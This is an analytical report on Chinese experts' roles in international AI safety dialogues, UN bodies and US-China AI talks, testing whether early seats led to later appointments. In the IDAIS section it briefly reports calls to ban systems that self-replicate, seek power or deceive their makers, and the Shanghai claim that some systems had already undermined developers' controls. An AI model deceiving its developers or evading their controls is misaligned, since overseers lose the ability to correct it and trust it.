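Yao and Zhang helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. These are private meetings of scientists and governance experts, who end each session with a joint statement. The organisers normally invite the people who sign, so a signature is better evidence of standing than one on an open letter. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four sessions. The table's last column counts only those who worked at institutions in mainland China, which excludes, for example, a Chinese doctoral student in Zurich.

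| Session | Main proposals | Signatories from China |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, limits that trigger a shutdown | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | 15 |

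The Beijing statement was the most specific. Its signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Shanghai the group concentrated on deception and argued that some systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' controls.

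Yao is the only Chinese participant who signed all four statements. Zeng signed the first three but not the Shanghai one, although his Cambridge co-author, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, did. The reason Zeng didn't sign is not public. Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying signed the Beijing statement and every later one.

In 2023 Zeng is listed as a laboratory director and founder of a Center for Long-term AI. In both 2024 lists his entry includes the UN advisory body, which he had joined in October 2023, but not UNESCO or the WHO. The newer UN title seems to have replaced the older ones, at least where space was short.

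A fifth session produced a declaration in London on cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the signatories, including the university's own experts, saw cyber events as a warning about biological risks and possible loss of control.

### Singapore and the commission on military AI

Zeng took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 as dean of a new safety institute in Beijing. He also became a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government started. His biography from HCSS, the think tank in The Hague that serves as the commission's secretariat, lists nearly all his roles: the UN advisory body, the UNESCO and WHO groups, China's National Governance Committee and the Security Council briefing.

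That biography also mentions a fellowship at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR's page on Zeng uses almost the same wording, so he or his staff probably supplied both. Both list the UN posts before the National Governance Committee, while the Singapore page reverses the order. Zeng may have adapted his biography to the audience, putting UN work first for people concerned with disarmament.

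The military posts best support the idea that one UN role leads to another. His Security Council briefing had dealt with weapons and nuclear decisions, which are much closer to the commission's subject than UNESCO's work was. But it is unclear when the fellowship began, and the network he had founded on defence AI and arms control could also have led to both invitations.

Chinese media also used the UN title. In October 2025 CGTN's *Expert* (2025), a report by China's international state broadcaster, introduced Zeng as a professor and a member of the UN's advisory body, a year after the body published its final report. The title suited a programme about global governance, but his China Daily byline in 2022 had mentioned only domestic posts, so the change suggests that a foreign appointment had become useful to him at home.

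### China's safety association and Beijing's institute

Other countries wanted a Chinese counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) emerged as a coalition of existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment traces its creation to years of effort by influential figures in Chinese AI policy.

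AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the roles of the association's best-known leaders. Fu Ying has been the main public spokesperson, Yao provides scientific credibility, and Xue, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, connects technical experts with policymakers. The other leaders on the association's website are Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Xu Wei of Tsinghua, and Zeng.

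Of these seven people, only Zeng is known to have held a seat on an international AI body before 2023. The association's founders evidently needed a diplomat, a famous scientist, a policy adviser and the heads of large institutions. AI Frontiers stresses the association's limited resources, which may explain why it relies so heavily on its leaders' reputations.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is more closely tied to one man, Yi Zeng. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* describes him as the institute's founding dean and as director of a Beijing laboratory on "superalignment", research on keeping AI far more capable than people in line with human intentions. The institute is separate from the association, though its name resembles that of a national body.

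Zeng brought long-standing colleagues with him. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study from the China-based World Internet Conference, groups the institute's contributors with those of his laboratory and the Institute of Automation. They include Lu Enmeng and Huangfu Cunqing, who wrote the 2018 comparison of AI principles with him. Anna Abramova of Russia, who served on the UN advisory body with Zeng, also contributed. Her contribution is a small but concrete example of a contact from a UN seat reappearing in later work, though the invitation may have come from Zeng's side.

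### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to NewPages' *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. Neither of the two members from China had been prominent in the earlier bodies.

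Song Haitao, born in 1986, is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a large research institute, since 2023. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes Song as connecting technical work with policymaking and industry, and Wang mainly as an engineer and founder. Its biographies mention no earlier UN seat for either.

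Zhang Linghan, one of the two Chinese members of the UN advisory body, was not appointed to the UN's AI panel, but she commented on it for the Chinese press. Li (2026) reports in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* that she expected the panel to give policymakers an objective assessment and to help coordinate a response to any global AI crisis. It is unknown whether she or Zeng applied.

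Some experts from other countries have worked on both the safety report and the UN panel. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the report's panel and later joined the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are also UN panel members. None of the known Chinese contributors to the safety report is on the UN panel. Either the UN or those who put names forward wanted new people from China.

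The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Fudan University (2026) highlights Wang and Song as two of the report's 40 co-authors, so China's members had a formal part in the whole text. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

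The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 UN member states invited. Governments' own representatives spoke for them, including a White House adviser for the United States and a senior official for the European Union. Tanner and colleagues do not name a Chinese speaker. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building poorer countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

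At the ITU's AI for Good summit, held in Geneva the same week, CAICT launched an initiative for sharing methods of testing large models. The academy had helped assemble Chinese experts for the first summit in 2017 and had provided a vice-chair of the WHO and ITU focus group on health. It had remained active in Geneva for nine years, though the people involved had changed.

China was meanwhile building its own forum. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. If the organization grows, the Chinese government will have more say over which Chinese experts foreigners meet.

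### The US-China dialogue

Before May 2026, the Chinese and US governments had held one official dialogue on AI risk, in May 2024. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), that dialogue led to an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but formal discussions then stopped for two years. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's confirmation on 19 May.

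The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within eight weeks, but they took four months to happen. On 20 September he met a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting mainly as economic and trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which placed the AI dialogue under the same trade mechanism. The best-known Chinese negotiator after He was Li Chenggang, who handles trade. The published accounts name no AI scientist or ethicist.

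The agenda was nevertheless close to the experts' concerns. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that by November Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

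Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep the technology under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The more specific commitment therefore rests on the American account. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

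Around the May summit, Chinese experts on international relations published essays with their own proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua wanted narrow cooperation, such as technical exchanges on evaluating models and a way to communicate about incidents, partly because a malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the nuclear agreement to other nuclear powers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured reciprocal reporting of safety incidents but warned that China would not accept rules the United States had defined alone. Some of these ideas resemble what Bessent announced, but they are standard measures that both governments could have reached without reading the essays.

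### Two lists of names

A rough way to test whether earlier seats led to later roles is to compare everyone found with an earlier seat against everyone found in the later venues. List A contains Chinese experts who held a seat before 2023. It excludes diplomats and international officials such as Zhao Houlin, and people who only gave a talk.

| List A | Seat | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | World Economic Forum councils; WHO and UNESCO expert groups | 2018–2020; from 2019; from 2020 |
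| Jack Ma | Co-chair, UN panel on digital cooperation | 2018–2019 |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Co-chair, World Economic Forum's AI Council | From 2019 |
| Gong Ke | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board; president, World Federation of Engineering Organizations | Board dates unclear; 2019–2022 |
| Liu Tangli | Convenor in SC 42 | 2018–2022 |
| Sun Ning | Secretary, then convenor, of an SC 42 working group | Convenor from 2022 |
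| Ma Wanzhong, Meng Lingzhong, Li Ruiqi, Cao Xiaoqi | Project editors in SC 42 | In the plans for 2020, 2022 or both |
| Yang Qiang | Chair, IEEE group on federated learning | From 2018; standard published 2021 |
| Xu Shan | Vice-chair, WHO and ITU focus group on health | By 2019 |
| Peng Liang | Vice-chair, the focus group's working group on regulation | 2019 |
| Wu Jianrong | Leader on endoscopy, same focus group | After the group's start in 2018 |

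List B consists of people at Chinese institutions who signed an IDAIS statement up to 2025, were appointed by a frontier-risk body, or were featured as participants in a meeting. It includes the leaders of China's safety association and institute but excludes government delegates, to match List A. Signatures on open letters do not count.

| List B: venue | Names not already in a row above |
|---|---|
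| IDAIS statements, 2023 to 2025 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Tang Jie, Yang Chao, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Hu Naying |
| IDAIS meeting in Shanghai (attended) and CnAISDA | Zhou Bowen |
| UN advisory body | Zhang Linghan |
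| *International AI Safety Report* | Kwan Yee Ng |
| UN scientific panel | Song Haitao, Wang Jian |
| Security Council, Singapore, GC REAIM and Beijing-AISI | None (Zeng in each case) |

List A has 14 people, List B has 30, and only Zeng is on both. The result depends on what counts as a seat and as a venue, so the next table includes three other versions.

| Version | Share of A found in B | Share of B found in A | The same without Zeng |
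|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0 of 13; 0 of 29 |
| A without the ten technical and health-testing posts | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 0 of 3; 0 of 29 |
| A with seven named speakers at AI for Good added | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%); 2 of 29 (7%) |
| B reduced to members, advisers and writers of international panels | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 0 of 13; 0 of 6 |

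The third version adds Xue and Zhang Hongjiang, who both spoke in Geneva in 2017. Zhang, then at ByteDance, later became founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and signed three IDAIS statements. A talk at a large summit is a very slight connection, and both men's careers could explain their later invitations.

By the same test, rank within China is a better predictor of who appears in List B. Of the seven members of the National Governance Committee in 2019, at least three (Xue, Zeng and Gao Qiqi) are in List B. Excluding Zeng, who is also in List A, that is at least two of six, compared with none of the other 13 people in List A. The comparison somewhat favours the committee, because its members worked on AI governance, whereas most people in List A worked on standards or medical software.

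These numbers are too small for precise conclusions, since one more match would double the overlap. Both lists are also incomplete. List A has almost no ordinary members of standards groups, and List B leaves out the London signatories and Singapore's other Chinese participants. Many people in List B are company founders or young researchers who had little chance of a UN seat in 2019, so the low share of List B found in List A is less informative than the share of List A found in List B. Even a large overlap would not prove that the seats caused the later invitations, since the same abilities could have earned both.

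### The cases behind the count

Zeng is the only person whose record fits the idea that a seat raises an expert's standing, but his record is also the hardest to interpret. He took on more international roles after 2023 than anyone else in List B, but he already had his national post and Cambridge contacts before he joined either UN expert group. Beijing nominated him for one of the later roles, and the scientists who ran IDAIS had other reasons to know him. MIRI, which collects Chinese statements on extreme risk, notes that he expanded on his views about superintelligence in a March 2024 interview. Few Chinese academics with official posts spoke so openly on the subject, and that alone could explain why he kept being invited.

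Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who convened IDAIS and chose guests for it, show that a host had little need for an earlier seat on a multilateral ethics body. Yao was already a famous scientist, and Zhang had been president of Baidu. Yao's institute in Shanghai was a partner in the 2025 session.

Xue and Fu Ying owe their positions more to policy. Foreign participants who wanted their proposals to reach the State Council had an obvious reason to include them.

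None of the ten people in standards and health testing is in List B, even though Cao Xiaoqi had edited an international document on the controllability of AI systems. Their employers have been better represented. CAICT, for example, sent Xu Shan to the health group and later Wei Kai and Hu Naying to the Shanghai dialogue. Experience in international committees may therefore have helped the institutions but not the individuals who sat on them.

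Jack Ma, who co-chaired a UN panel but has no place in the later venues, is the clearest counterexample among the famous. His absence may have another cause, since he largely withdrew from public life after Chinese regulators stopped the share listing of his company Ant Group in late 2020. Gong Ke and Kai-Fu Lee are also missing, and their absence is harder to explain.

Song and Wang, by contrast, reached the UN panel, the most formal international appointment available in 2026, without any known seat before 2023 or any part in IDAIS. Wang had built a major company's cloud business, and Song ran an institute in Shanghai. Industry and domestic position probably mattered more for them than international experience.

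### How much the experts sway Beijing

The experts have had chances to persuade officials in person. After the sessions in Beijing and Shanghai, IDAIS participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposed red lines. But organisers tend to describe their own meetings favourably, and the officials may only have been polite to a Turing Award winner.

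According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the views that Chinese experts published around the May summit helped to shape debate within China but did not represent official policy. The newsletter gives one example of an international text entering that debate. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global problem. The essay also argued that only China and the United States could lead the way to an effective system of rules.

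The government has not followed the experts on slowing development. Zeng signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, but when American technology leaders called for slower development on safety grounds in 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times. Chinese officials also suspected that such appeals served American companies, some of which had accused Chinese firms of copying their models.

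Xi's demand in Shenzhen for permanent human control sounds more like the scientists' statements, but it is weak evidence of their influence because Chinese diplomats had asked for human control of military AI in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. The scientists have probably been more successful at making the subject respectable and founding institutions to study it than at changing what the government will agree to.

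### Do hosts invite the people they already know?

A sceptic could argue, with good support, that List B mainly records the contacts of a small group of foreign researchers. Fourteen of the 30 people on it come from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Eleven of the 25 IDAIS signatories signed more than once. Two of the newer signatories, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, work at Yao's institute.

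The objection weakens any claim that these are the most important Chinese voices on frontier risk. It matters less for the comparison of explanations, because familiarity is one of the explanations being compared. A host could have come to know someone through an earlier seat. But for 13 of the 14 people in List A, the seat did not lead to any of the later venues found here, and the 14th, Zeng, already knew people in the field.

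The objection also applies more to some venues than to others. Both Chinese members of the UN scientific panel came from outside the IDAIS circle, and the Chinese government selected the country's nominee for the safety report. Even the IDAIS circle grew in Shanghai, where eight Chinese signatories were new, including a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two people from CAICT.

Chinese experts who regularly attend international meetings can still give their hosts a misleading picture of Chinese opinion. Researchers who met only IDAIS participants would have heard Chinese colleagues call for red lines and verification, and might have expected the Chinese government to welcome appeals for restraint. But in September 2026 the Americans were negotiating with He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, who dealt mainly with tariffs.
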